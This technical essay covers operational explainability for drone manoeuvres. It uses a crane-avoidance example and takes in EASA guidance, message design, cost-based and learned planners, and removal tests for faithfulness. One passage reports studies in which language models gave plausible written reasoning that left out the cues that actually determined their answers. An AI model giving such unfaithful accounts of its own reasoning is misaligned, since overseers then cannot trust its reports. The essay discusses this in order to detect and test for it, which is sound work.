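The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a similar exercise in its Concept Paper Issue 02, which covers aviation systems that use machine learning. EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for giving users understandable information on how a system reached its result. It separately covers the more technical explanations that engineers and accident investigators need. Under Objective EXP-10, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should describe the need for an explanation for each output that is relevant to the user's tasks. EASA doesn't say how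 great the need has to be. A table like the one above, with a row for each output, would be a reasonable way to meet the objective.

### How explanations change as the drone gains authority

How much the operator needs to know also depends on how much authority the system has to make decisions. EASA expects that users will understand less of the logic behind a system's actions as the system gains authority. Issue 02 has six levels of authority, and EASA expects a different kind of explanation at each.

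| Level | Who decides and acts | Explanation EASA expects | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The software adds to the information on display; the human decides | Nothing beyond existing design rules | Software outlines the crane on the live video |
| 1B | The software suggests options; the human chooses | Enough to support the choice | Software proposes two detours and the operator picks one |
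| 2A | The software acts; the human can check every decision and step in at any time | Feedback on what the software decided and did | The drone flies a detour after the operator approves it |
| 2B | The software makes some decisions itself and can share out tasks with the human | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan | The operator reports that the left-hand route is clear, and the drone proposes a new plan |
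| 3A | The software decides and acts; the human overrides it when safety requires, after an alert | Enough to decide whether to override | One operator oversees several drones |
| 3B | The software decides and acts without a human | None, because there is no user | A fully autonomous flight |

The crane flight is hard to classify as Level 2 or Level 3A. The operator's veto on the detour fits Level 2, which requires that the human be able to intervene in the system's decisions or actions throughout. But the braking ends too quickly for anyone to intervene, and the operator may learn about the detour only from an alert while watching another drone. One of EASA's examples of Level 3A is a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

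Designers of multi-drone systems have little guidance, because Issue 02 contains detailed objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. For Level 3A, EASA says little more than that the user will need an appropriate level of explanation or information to override the system. These designers can use the Level 2 objectives, but their operators will have less attention to give each drone.

A drone's EASA level stays the same throughout a flight because it reflects the greatest authority the system can have. If an operator withdraws a DroneResponse drone's permission to track victims, the drone is temporarily allowed to do less, but its level doesn't change. The designer therefore has to prepare explanations for the most independent behaviour the drone is capable of.

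EASA classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, and excludes tasks that conventional software performs. If the drone at the crane used a trained model to recognise obstacles and a hand-written program to compare routes, the classification would cover the detection of the boom but not the choice of the right-hand detour. A designer should explain both, because the operator has to judge the detour and has no reason to care which kind of software produced it.

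### EASA's six suggestions at the crane

Under EASA's objective EXP-11, explanations should be clear and unambiguous. Users should perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of the task and be able to act on them. Under EXP-12, explanations should also be relevant, and EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. The message "Obstacle avoided" could meet EXP-11, but it fails EXP-12 because the operator can't use it to judge whether the path change was appropriate.

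EASA suggests six kinds of information that an explanation might contain. They are examples, so an explanation can meet EXP-12 without including all six.

| Kind of information | At the crane | When the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get past the crane without flying over people; hover so that the operator can object | In flight, when the movement doesn't make it obvious |
| Assumptions and context used in training the model | The obstacle detector may have learned mainly from daylight images | In training |
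| Usual way of reasoning | The path planner adds up penalties for length, people below and closeness to obstacles | In training; in flight, only the factor that decided the choice |
| Context | Boom ahead, 120 m ceiling, people on the left, river on the right | In flight |
| Trade-offs | The right-hand detour is 140 m longer than the left-hand one but crosses nobody | In flight |
| Data sources | The drone's sensors found the boom; a map shows people on the left | In flight, if the source could change the decision |

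Stating the drone's goal is most useful when it is hovering to wait for a reply, because this looks the same as a fail-safe hover. The words "waiting for reply" would be enough to distinguish the two.

The explanation should include context because the operator can check it and sometimes correct it. An operator watching the live video can see whether the boom exists, and one in contact with ground staff may know that the people on the left have gone. If the screen showed only a total penalty for each route, the operator would have no fact to correct.

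The explanation should include the source of the drone's information, which can be as important as the information itself. EASA gives the example of two airline pilots who need to use the same weather source, because the values and their reliability can differ between sources. If the drone's information about the people at the crane comes from a map loaded before take-off, an operator with newer information has a good reason to reject the detour. If the drone's camera shows people there now, the operator should probably accept it. Adding "(map)" or "(camera)" to the message lengthens it by only one word.

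Assumptions behind the model and the planner's penalty weights belong mostly in training. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system beforehand and later use to work out for themselves why it acted as it did. An operator who knows that the planner takes longer routes to avoid flying over people won't be surprised by the right-hand detour. EASA also suggests telling users in advance about settings their company has changed. For a drone company, that could include a stricter rule about flying over people.

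Those weights would be of little use during the hover. An operator who reads that people accounted for 60% of a route's penalty still doesn't know whether anybody is there. But the operator needs an immediate warning when flight conditions no longer match the training assumptions, as when a low sun shines into the camera.

A good explanation doesn't have to increase the operator's trust. EASA lists many influences on trust besides explanations, including experience with the system and its predictability, and notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust. If the message at the crane helps the operator discover that the drone mistook glare for the crane's boom, it is useful even though the operator then trusts the drone less.

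A short explanation can easily just repeat the software's answer. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway, and searches for the order that lets the last aircraft land or depart soonest. In the paper's example, two aircraft swap places, and the controller sees when each should use the runway, with a short note about the new order.

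The developers considered several ways to explain an aircraft's place in the order and chose the simplest, the expected runway time. A controller can compare that time with their own estimate. But the example doesn't include the cause of the swap, such as an arriving aircraft changing speed or a departing one starting its engines. The controller has to click to see the steps behind the change. That may suit someone who has been following the traffic, but a drone operator who has just switched screens needs the cause in the first message.

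Venditti and colleagues based the design on early sessions in which controllers tried rough prototypes. They report no measurements of whether the explanations helped controllers recognise a bad suggestion.

### What the drone expects to happen next

Neither EASA's six suggestions nor the explanation that Agrawal and colleagues propose specifically includes the system's prediction of what will happen next. An operator could read all the recommended information and still not know whether the samples will arrive on time.

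A model by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory covers this. They published it in 2014 for people who supervise robots and other software agents, under the name "situation awareness-based agent transparency". The model starts from the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) and sets out what a display should show to support each one:

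- **What the agent is doing and trying to achieve.** The drone is holding in front of a boom and plans to go right.
- **Why it is doing this.** The ceiling rules out a climb, and the left-hand route crosses people.
- **What it expects to happen, and how certain that is.** The detour will add about 22 s, and the drone will arrive with about 25% of its battery.

EASA's "goal" fits the first of these. Context, reasoning, trade-offs and data sources fit the second. The third adds the effect on the mission, which may determine whether the operator accepts the detour. A 22 s delay is harmless for most medical samples, but arriving with less than the minimum battery reserve would not be.

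Chen's model also covers uncertainty. The 25% figure is a forecast, and a headwind could lower it. If the likely range were 23% to 26%, the operator could accept the detour without seeing the range, because even the worst case is above the 20% minimum. If the range were 17% to 27%, an explanation that gave only the 25% figure would leave out the most important fact about the route, which is that it could take the drone below the minimum.

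### A message in five parts

Together, these ideas give a message with five parts. The table shows a poor and a better version for the crane.

| Part | Poor version | What is wrong with it | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone detected, and where | "Obstacle detected." | The operator doesn't know what to look for, or where | "Crane boom 18 m ahead, not on map." |
| What the drone is doing | "Avoidance manoeuvre in progress." | It lumps together the braking, which is over, and the detour, which hasn't started | "Holding. Next: right, over river." |
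| Why this and not the obvious alternative | "Optimal path selected." | It contains no fact that the operator could check or dispute | "Left crosses people (map). Climb breaks 120 m ceiling." |
| Effect on the mission | "Clearance 9 m. Battery 25%." | It gives numbers without the limits that apply to them | "Detour adds 22 s. Battery on arrival 25%, minimum 20%." |
| What the operator can do, and by when | "Intervene if necessary." | It gives no options and no deadline, and doesn't say what happens if the operator does nothing | "Goes right in 5 s. Reject to keep holding." |

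The better version has 41 words, counting numbers and units, and takes about 10 s to read at a normal speed of four words a second, twice as long as the hover. The designer can lengthen the hover or move some of the message out of the text. A countdown on the "reject" button could replace the written deadline, and an arrow on the map could replace "right, over river". The number of items an operator can take in at once also limits how much the message can contain.

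#### Choosing the alternative

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the drone did one thing rather than a named alternative. The operator has no time to name the alternative, so the designer has to guess which one they have in mind. A good guess is any route that looks better on the screen. At the crane, the left-hand route is shorter and stays farther from the boom. Climbing is also an obvious choice to anyone who has flown a drone over an obstacle. The message therefore covers both, but it doesn't mention turning back, which few operators would expect at this point.

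The two rejected routes also differ in what the operator can do about them. The ceiling is fixed for this mission, but the people on the left may have moved since the drone received its map. If they have gone, the left-hand detour is better in every respect shown on the screen. The wording should make this difference clear, so "breaks 120 m ceiling" is better than the vague "climb unsuitable".

#### Letting the operator correct the reason

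A "left is clear" button alongside the "reject" button would let an operator who knows that the left-hand route is clear tell the path planner. After a rejection alone, the planner still has the same information and will probably propose the same route again.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this kind of reply in their building-fire scenario. Several drones have planned how to map the building when firefighters notice smoke in a different area. The firefighters add this to the shared information, and the drones change their plan without a direct command. One starts using a thermal camera to look for victims through the windows. At the crane, a mistaken "left is clear" could send the drone over people, so the drone should check the ground with its camera before flying there.

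#### Including the disadvantages

The better version leaves out the 9 m clearance because no limit applies to it in this example, and the number could lead an operator to reject a good detour. It includes the extra time and battery the detour uses, because an operator who saw only the advantages would have nothing to weigh against them. In strong wind, 9 m could become a concern, so the message should include the clearance and the margin the drone needs in that wind.

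All of this works only if the message gives the factors that determined the route. If the planner avoided the left because of a weak radio signal but the message gives people as the reason, an operator who marks the left as clear of people has not addressed why the planner avoided it.

#### Using the template for other events

Some events need only part of the template. If the drone brakes for a bird and then flies on, a log entry with the first two parts is enough. If it stays over a person in the water, the message needs all five parts and might read: "Person in water below. Staying overhead. Not returning: no boat or other drone nearby. Battery lasts 6 min, then lands in water as beacon. Last chance to order return: 2 min."

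Here the battery sets the deadline, because after two minutes the drone can no longer reach its launch point. At the crane, the designer chose the five-second deadline and could have chosen ten. Operators may treat the two kinds of deadline differently if they know which is which, and training is a good place to teach the difference.

### What EASA requires today

EASA's explainability objectives are not yet binding on drone makers. EASA published them as guidance in Concept Paper Issue 02 in March 2024, and writes in the foreword that the document "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

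The formal rules are at the proposal stage. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-information site, gives the original deadline for comments as 10 February 2026. AVweb reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

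According to 120magl, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and would require operational explainability in a section on human-centred design. It would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning while in use. A multi-drone system at Level 3A would also fall outside its scope.

EASA has started to address that level in a newer concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which it published on 3 June 2026. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the paper adds Level 3 and two further techniques: reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August. Like Issue 02, the paper is guidance, and it is still a draft.

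mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. An operator with several drones often works this way. The alert may be the first they hear of a manoeuvre, so it has to give more context than an alert for someone who has been watching throughout. EASA also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system takes over the human's monitoring role.

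According to a post by mefby, proposed Issue 03 keeps the distinction between explanations for users and explanations for engineers and investigators. Neither the post nor EASA's announcement mentions a change to Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-12, but the post covers only the foreword and introduction, and the announcement is brief. A company that cites these objectives in an application should give the issue number and compare the wording of the two versions.

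EASA plans to include drones in the scope of the binding rules. Its terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including 2019/945 on unmanned aircraft systems, 2019/947 on their operation, 2024/1107 on their airworthiness and 2021/664 on U-space, the EU's framework for managing drone traffic. The current proposal sets out a general framework. EASA told the aviation publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal would link this framework to existing aviation regulations.

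Until that second proposal is final, a company with a small delivery drone can't know which explainability requirements will apply to it. But the terms of reference name Issue 02 as the basis for the rulemaking, so a company that records now which manoeuvres need an explanation, and what the operator could do with each explanation, can probably reuse most of that work.

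## Finding the real reason for the manoeuvre

A message with all five parts can still give the wrong reason. If the designers attached "left crosses people" to every right-hand detour in the city, that reason would sound plausible even when the left-hand route was empty and the drone went right because that way was shorter.

A faithful explanation states the factors that actually determined the manoeuvre. How a designer finds these factors depends on the kind of software that produced the manoeuvre.

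| Software | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and state machines | The condition that fired, with the measured value and the limit | "Obstacle 3.3 s ahead, limit 4 s" |
| Optimising controller | The limit that held the drone back | "Slowed to 7.8 m/s: view ahead only 10 m" |
| Cost-based path planner | The costs that differ between the chosen route and the one the operator expected | "Left crosses people for 8 s" |
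| Learned policy | An estimate of which inputs mattered, which the designer then has to test | "Turned left: edge of tree" |

### Conditions that fire and limits that bind

The reason for a manoeuvre is easiest to find when the drone follows explicit rules. Many fail-safes are state machines, programs that are always in one named state, such as "cruise", "brake" or "return", and switch to another when a condition becomes true. The program can log the condition that triggered each switch, which gives the reason without any further analysis. For example, if the crane drone brakes for anything less than 4 s ahead, it brakes for the boom because it would cover the 40 m to it in 3.3 s at 12 m/s, and the log records that condition.

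The log can still be misleading when several conditions are true at once. If a drone has lost its radio link and is also low on battery, a program that checks the link first may record only the lost link. An operator who restores the link will then wonder why the drone keeps flying home. The program should record every condition that was true at the time. An entry such as "Obstacle 3.3 s ahead" can also be wrong about the obstacle while giving the software's actual reason for braking, for example if the software mistook glare for an obstacle.

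An optimising controller recalculates the best speed and direction for the next few seconds, many times a second. It looks for the commands *u* with the lowest cost *J* that respect a set of limits *g*:

minimise J(u), subject to g₁(u) ≤ 0, g₂(u) ≤ 0, and so on

A limit is binding if the solution lies exactly on it and a looser limit would allow a better solution. For each limit, many solvers return a Lagrange multiplier, which measures roughly how much the solution would improve if the limit were slightly looser. If the multiplier is zero, the limit made no difference and the explanation can leave it out.

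For example, a drone might have to be able to stop within the range of its sensors. If fog cuts that range to 10 m, a drone with the same reaction time and braking as in the crane flight can fly no faster than about 7.8 m/s. The operator sees it slow down in what looks like empty air because it has to stay within that speed limit.

Designers should be careful when ranking limits by their multipliers, because one may be measured per metre of height and another per degree of tilt. Multipliers also describe only the effect of small changes to a limit. A minimum distance from the boom can explain how closely the drone passed it, but not why the drone passed on the right. Passing on the left is a separate solution, and loosening a limit by a few centimetres won't turn the right-hand route into the left-hand one. The designer has to compare whole routes to explain the choice of side.

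### What each detour cost

The crane drone's path planner gives every route a cost in points:

cost = extra metres + 30 × seconds over people + 50 × each metre of clearance short of 10

Here 10 m of sideways clearance is a preference, and the planner may trade it for something else.

| | Left detour | Right detour | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra distance | 120 | 260 | Left, by 140 |
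| People | 30 × 8 = 240 | 0 | Right, by 240 |
| Clearance short of 10 m | 0 | 50 × 1 = 50 | Left, by 50 |
| Total | 360 | 310 | Right, by 50 |

The people are the only factor in favour of going right. They outweigh the other two factors combined, so a faithful explanation has to mention them.

The table omits a climb because it would break the 120 m ceiling, and the planner discards such routes without calculating a cost. It would therefore be false to say that climbing costs more. The ceiling determined the route as much as the people did. Climbing 65 m and descending again would add about 130 m, and if nobody was below, it would have been the lowest-cost route.

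A planner doesn't always have a cost for the route the operator expected, because the search may have dropped that route early. The designer then needs a second search, using the same map and weights, for the best route that passes to the left of the crane. Suppose a wider left-hand detour could avoid the people by flying 330 m extra. Its cost would be 330 points, less than the 360 of the direct left-hand route, so the real reason for going right would be distance. Telling the operator that the drone went right to avoid people would compare the chosen route with an unnecessarily bad alternative.

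The second search may find a left-hand route that is better than the one the drone chose, since many planners stop once they have a good route. The drone should then offer the better route instead of justifying the first one.

The designer can also use the calculation to see how close the decision was. The planner would choose the left-hand detour if the weight on people were below 23.75 points per second, because 120 + 8 × 23.75 = 310. At a company that had set the weight to 20, the same drone would fly over the people. It would also fly over them at the current weight if the crossing took 6 s, since the left-hand detour would then total 300 points. The planner has no rule against flying over people and instead adds points for each second spent above them. An operator who took the words "left crosses people" to mean there was such a rule could be badly surprised on another flight.

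The decision is just as sensitive to the boom's position. If the clearance on the right were 8 m, the two detours would tie at 360.

In one sentence for the operator:

"Going right: 140 m longer and 1 m under the preferred 10 m clearance, but left crosses people for 8 s."

The finished crane message left out the 9 m clearance because it breaks no limit. But the planner penalised the right-hand detour for being 1 m short of the preferred 10 m, and an operator who asks for the full comparison should see that. The word "preferred" keeps the operator from mistaking 10 m for a limit. The sentence has 21 words and takes about 5 s to read, which is as long as the drone hovers.

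### A quadrotor that explains its turns

A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into flight commands, so it has no conditions or cost terms to read out. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose. Reinforcement learning usually sets these numbers in simulation by rewarding progress and penalising mistakes.

He, Aouf and Song (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, built an early drone that is steered by a neural network and also explains its commands. The network receives a depth image, in which each pixel is a distance, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, and the drone's forward, vertical and turning speeds. It outputs new forward, climb and turning speeds ten times a second. The researchers trained it among simulated boulders,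 with a penalty for coming within 5 m of one, and the drone reached the goal about 80% of the time.

To explain a command, He and colleagues calculate how much each input contributed to it. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. The players here are the inputs, together with visual features that the network extracts from the depth image. The winnings are the network's output. For an input *i*, the formula is:

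contribution of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

*S* is any group of the *n* inputs that doesn't include *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their real values. The formula takes a weighted average of how much the output changes when *i* is added to each possible group. Each additional input doubles the number of groups, so the drone uses an approximation called DeepSHAP, which is fast enough to run during the flight.

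The calculation needs a reference input, because an input can't be left out. He and colleagues chose a depth image without obstacles and a drone that has just taken off, 70 m from the goal and pointing at it. For this reference, the network outputs a forward speed of 3.71 m/s and almost no climb. Every explanation accounts for the difference between the actual command and the reference command.

The user sees a sentence and a heat map. To write the sentence, the software sorts each output into one of three ranges, such as "slow down", "maintain" and "speed up", and names the two inputs that contributed most. The heat map colours the parts of the depth image that influenced a command.

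In one simulated flight, the first command was to slow down, keep altitude and turn right, mainly because of the angle to the goal. That explanation is good because the drone wasn't yet facing the goal. Later, close to a boulder, the command was to slow down, climb and turn right, and the main reason given was "CNN feature". The CNN (convolutional neural network) is the part of the software that processes the image, so the operator learns only that something in the image mattered.

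The researchers plotted the individual visual features and interpreted them by eye. One feature responded to both edges of the boulder and contributed most to slowing down. Another responded to the right edge and the open space beside it, and the researchers attributed the right turn to it. Yet their description of the heat map for the same moment mentions the boulder's left edge. The heat map and the feature plot may emphasise different things, but an operator with five seconds couldn't resolve the discrepancy.

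For the real flights, the network was retrained with the real drone's flight-control software, at a fixed height of 5 m and a maximum speed of 1 m/s. Four of five flights around a large tree succeeded. In one flight, the network turned the drone left at 23.3° per second because of the tree's edge, and at 10.2° per second a second later. After another second the tree was outside the camera's view, and the drone turned right, back towards the goal. The explanation for this turn was the angle to the goal. It was probably faithful, because the network uses only the current image. But it left out that the tree was still beside the drone and no longer in its data, which is what an operator watching from the ground would most want to know.

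He and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone, and they call this kind of attribution "still pretty shallow".

### Why an attribution may not answer the question

He and colleagues motivate their work with a user who wants to know why the drone turned right and not left. Their method instead explains why the drone didn't fly on as it would in open air. An obstacle straight ahead can correctly explain that without explaining why the drone turned to one side rather than the other. An operator at the crane already knows that the boom is in the way, so being told this wouldn't help them understand the choice of direction.

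Attributions can also hide how the causes work together. Imagine a drone that stops if it detects an obstacle or if its battery is low, and suppose both are true. Each gets half the credit for the stop:

| Rule | Share for the obstacle | Share for the battery | If the obstacle disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either is true | ½ | ½ | The drone still stops |
| Stop only if both are true | ½ | ½ | The drone flies on |

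The shares are identical, yet an operator who knows that the obstacle is only glare would have to act differently in the two cases. This problem doesn't arise with the crane planner. It adds its costs together, so each factor's Shapley value is the difference already listed in the cost table, and the designer gains nothing by calculating it.

Another weakness of heat maps is that they show which part of the image mattered but not how it affected the decision. A bright patch on the boom could mean "too close", "probably a crane" or "unusually dark pixels". The operator will naturally choose the reading that makes sense to a human, which may be wrong if the network responded to something else.

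Heat maps are harder to use with newer policies because many of these policies don't act on the image itself. *CMRL* (Hong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for flying among obstacles from 1 cm to 5 m across. One network compresses each depth image into 64 numbers, and a second network combines these with those from earlier images into a memory of 256 numbers. The policy receives only this memory, the drone's own motion and the direction of the target.

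Without memory, a policy may swing back and forth or reverse its detour near a large obstacle that fills the view. In simulation, the new policy, which has memory, had a success rate 29 percentage points higher than its strongest competitor's in the environment with the largest obstacles and 47 points higher in the one with the smallest. But with memory, a gap that the camera captured some time earlier may cause a turn, and a heat map of the current image cannot show that gap.

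Compression adds a second problem, because thin obstacles such as wires cover few pixels and can vanish from the compressed version. Hong and colleagues note that a policy can then hit something it never perceived. An attribution can only divide credit among the data the policy received. Their design includes a decoder that can turn the compressed numbers back into an image. Designers could compare that image with the camera's, which might reveal a missing wire, although the researchers built the decoder for training and not for operators.

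Research on explaining reinforcement learning has grown quickly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Counterfactual explanations seem especially suited to operators. They identify what would have to be different for the software to act differently, for example that the drone would have gone left if the people had not been there. Saulières notes that such methods are still under-represented.

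The survey also covers reward decomposition, in which the network learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward and penalty. A designer can then compare two actions term by term, much as in the crane's cost table. The reward used by He and colleagues already had separate terms for progress towards the goal and closeness to obstacles, so it might have suited this technique. However, the terms would be the network's predictions, which can be wrong in a way that "8 s over people" on a map can't.

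### Reasons written by a language model

In their review *Explainable AI and monocular vision for enhanced UAV navigation in smart cities*, Javaid, Khan and colleagues (2025) suggest using language models to explain a drone's decisions in everyday words. They expect this to increase trust, but they did not measure whether it does.

In some recent drones, the language model does part of the navigating itself. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys drones that follow instructions such as "fly past the collapsed bridge". One system it lists, FlightGPT, writes out its reasoning step by step before it predicts where in a city its target is. The survey describes this reasoning as interpretable. The written steps are readable, but that does not show that they caused the prediction.

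Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) measured this for language models in general in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models justified their wrong answers with sensible-sounding arguments that systematically omitted the cue.

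*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to reason at length. When a hint inserted into a question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

The percentages don't carry over to drones, because they come from a quiz and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. But drones could well have the same problem, since their camera images are full of possible cues. A model might steer a drone away from a construction site because similar images in its training data were paired with a turn, and then write that it was keeping clear of a crane.

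A drone's explanation can also fail to match the real reason because of how the drone is built. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such drones into layers. A "brain" layer containing the language model interprets the task and plans, and a "cerebellum" layer turns the plan into flight. If the cerebellum layer swerves around a wire, the brain layer's text can't contain the reason, because the model wrote it before the wire appeared. The model could still produce a fluent answer if asked about the swerve afterwards.

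A language model is safer if it only puts the path planner's cost table into words. Even then it could add a reason that isn't in the table, such as wind, so a simple program should check every number and cause in the sentence against the log. For a message as short as the one at the crane, a fixed template works as well and needs no such check.

### Removing the cause in simulation

Both language-model studies relied on the same idea. The researchers added or removed a cue, saw whether the answer changed, and compared the result with the stated reason. A drone designer can do this in simulation, whatever kind of software produced the manoeuvre:

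1. Replay the recorded situation unchanged and confirm that the drone makes the same manoeuvre.
2. Remove the stated cause, leave everything else as it was, and run the flight again. If the manoeuvre stays the same, the stated cause probably wasn't necessary.
3. Move the cause, for example to the other route. The manoeuvre should change accordingly.
4. Remove things the explanation didn't mention. If that changes the manoeuvre, the explanation left out a cause.

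For the crane, the cost formula predicts the results:

| Change in the simulation | Left | Right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 310 | Goes right |
| Remove the people | 120 | 310 | Goes left, so the people were a real reason |
| Move the people under the right-hand route, for 8 s | 120 | 550 | Goes left |
| Give the right-hand route 10 m of clearance | 360 | 260 | Still goes right, so clearance wasn't the reason |
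| Shorten the crossing on the left to 6 s | 300 | 310 | Goes left over people, so their presence alone wasn't enough |

If the real drone's behaviour differs from this table, the explanation or the planner contains a mistake, which is worth finding before an operator relies on the message.

The test is more valuable for a learned policy, where nobody can predict the result from a formula. The flight around the tree by He and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. The drone stopped turning left as soon as the tree left the image, which suggests that the tree had caused the turn. But the angle to the goal had also changed. In a simulation, the designer could delete the tree and keep the angle the same.

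Designers need to decide beforehand what counts as a change. Passing the crane on the other side obviously does, while turning at 22° per second instead of 23° probably doesn't. If the software's output is partly random, as it is with many language models, designers have to run each version many times and compare how often each manoeuvre occurs.

Removing a cause of a manoeuvre may not change what the drone does, because another cause may be sufficient on its own. If a drone returns home with a lost link and a low battery, and either would have triggered the return, removing only one changes nothing, though both were good reasons. The designer therefore has to test removing both together as well as each one separately.

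Removing the tree by blanking out its pixels leaves a hole unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the hole. It is better to delete the tree from the simulated world and generate the image again. With a policy like that of Hong and colleagues, the tree must also be missing from the earlier images, or it will remain in the policy's memory.

The largest uncertainty is how well the simulation matches real flight. He and colleagues had to retrain their network before it could fly the real drone, and its steering was noticeably less smooth outdoors than in simulation. Chen and colleagues list this gap among the main obstacles to using language-guided drones. A designer can narrow it by starting from recorded flights, but a passed test is still mainly evidence about the simulated drone.

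### Validity in EASA's objectives

The European regulator EASA asks for faithful explanations but does not describe how to demonstrate that they are faithful. Under Objective EXP-17 of its Concept Paper Issue 02, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's tasks. Validity is one of five qualities that EASA wants in an explanation, along with understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. EASA suggests ways to comply with Objectives EXP-11 to EXP-16, which cover the other four qualities, but EXP-17 is a single sentence with no suggested method or pass mark.

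This gap matters because only EXP-17 requires an explanation to be true, so other objectives are easier to satisfy with a doubtful one. Under EXP-12, EASA accepts either the logic behind a decision or the weight given to each factor as information about the software's reasoning. EASA also allows companies to reuse the explanation methods they developed for engineers. A company could therefore turn a list of attributions from its developers' tools into a tidy message and make a fair case that it meets EXP-12.

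A sensible way to fill the gap would be to remove the stated cause and see whether the manoeuvre changes. For each type of message, the applicant could report how often the manoeuvre changed when the stated cause was removed, and how often it changed when something the message didn't mention was removed. Suppose the message gives people as the reason for 200 simulated detours, and removing them changes the route in 180. The applicant would then have to account for the other 20, either by finding another cause that was enough to produce the detour or by correcting the message. EASA would still have to decide what rate is good enough, which should probably depend on what the operator might do with a false reason.

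Such results are valid only while the software stays the same. Since the proposed rules exclude systems that keep learning in use, the drone would fly with the policy the company tested. The wording of EXP-17 may still change before it becomes binding.

### Explain the learned policy or read the planner?

Designers can avoid much of this work by choosing a planner whose decisions they can trace directly. The usual objection is that such planners perform worse. On the same small onboard computer, the network from He and colleagues could run 60 times a second, while a conventional avoidance program ran 10 times. Conventional systems also pass errors from one stage to the next, and their maps have a fixed resolution that can be too coarse to show a wire. Chen and colleagues describe conventional systems as highly interpretable but poor at adapting to changing surroundings.

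These advantages matter most in the collision-avoidance layer, where tenths of a second are important and the operator couldn't intervene anyway. They make little difference to the choice of a detour, because the drone is hovering and a planner that runs 10 times a second can make 50 attempts to find a route in 5 s. In He and colleagues' comparison, the conventional program also got the drone to its goal.

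A readable planner still has limits. If its cost formula had forty terms instead of three, the designer could still list the differences, but there would be too many to fit in a message. The planner also depends on other software for its facts. In the crane example, the information about people comes from a map, but on another drone it might come from a neural network that recognises people in camera images. The planner's reason would then be readable but could rest on a detection that nobody can explain.

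As a compromise, some researchers train a second, readable model to imitate the opaque one. Saulières lists 34 works that do this, half of them with decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. Imitation seems the weaker option for operators, because the explanation describes the imitator. If a decision tree agrees with the drone 95% of the time, the other 5% may well be the unusual manoeuvres that operators ask about. A policy that is readable from the start doesn't have this problem, since the rules in the explanation are the ones that control the drone.

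*Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) proposes a different combination, using machine learning and symbolic reasoning to explain how mobile robots navigate. Tian and colleagues' architecture suggests another combination. They surround the language model with a layer that monitors the flight and contains guardrails, which restrict what the drone may physically do. If a guardrail overrides the model, the designer can report the guardrail's condition as the reason for the manoeuvre, as with any other rule. If the guardrails allow the model's choice, they explain only why the manoeuvre was permitted.

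For a drone like the one at the crane, the most defensible design uses a readable planner for detours and learned software where it clearly performs better, such as in recognising obstacles. A company might have good reasons to let a learned policy choose the detours too, for instance in a forest where no map stays accurate for long. In that case, a heat map would not be enough of an explanation for operators. The company should at least run removal tests to measure how often the stated reason is the real one, and the drone should report "reason uncertain" for the kinds of manoeuvre that fail those tests.

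## When to explain, and in how much detail

Even a faithful reason is useless if it reaches the operator too late to affect a decision. How much time the operator has depends mainly on how quickly the drone can stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At the crane, the drone covers 3.6 m during its 0.3 s reaction time and another 18 m while braking from 12 m/s at 4 m/s², or 21.6 m in total. The sensors detect the boom from 40 m away, which leaves 18.4 m. The drone covers that in 1.5 s, so it hits the boom if it starts to react more than 1.5 s after detecting it.

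At four words a second, an operator could read six words in that time and would have none left for a decision. If the drone had to stop at least 9 m short of the boom, the operator would have only 0.8 s. A slower drone leaves much more time:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time before the drone must react |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 6.3 m | 5.6 s |
| 9 m/s | 12.8 m | 3.0 s |
| 12 m/s | 21.6 m | 1.5 s |
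| 15 m/s | 32.6 m | 0.5 s |

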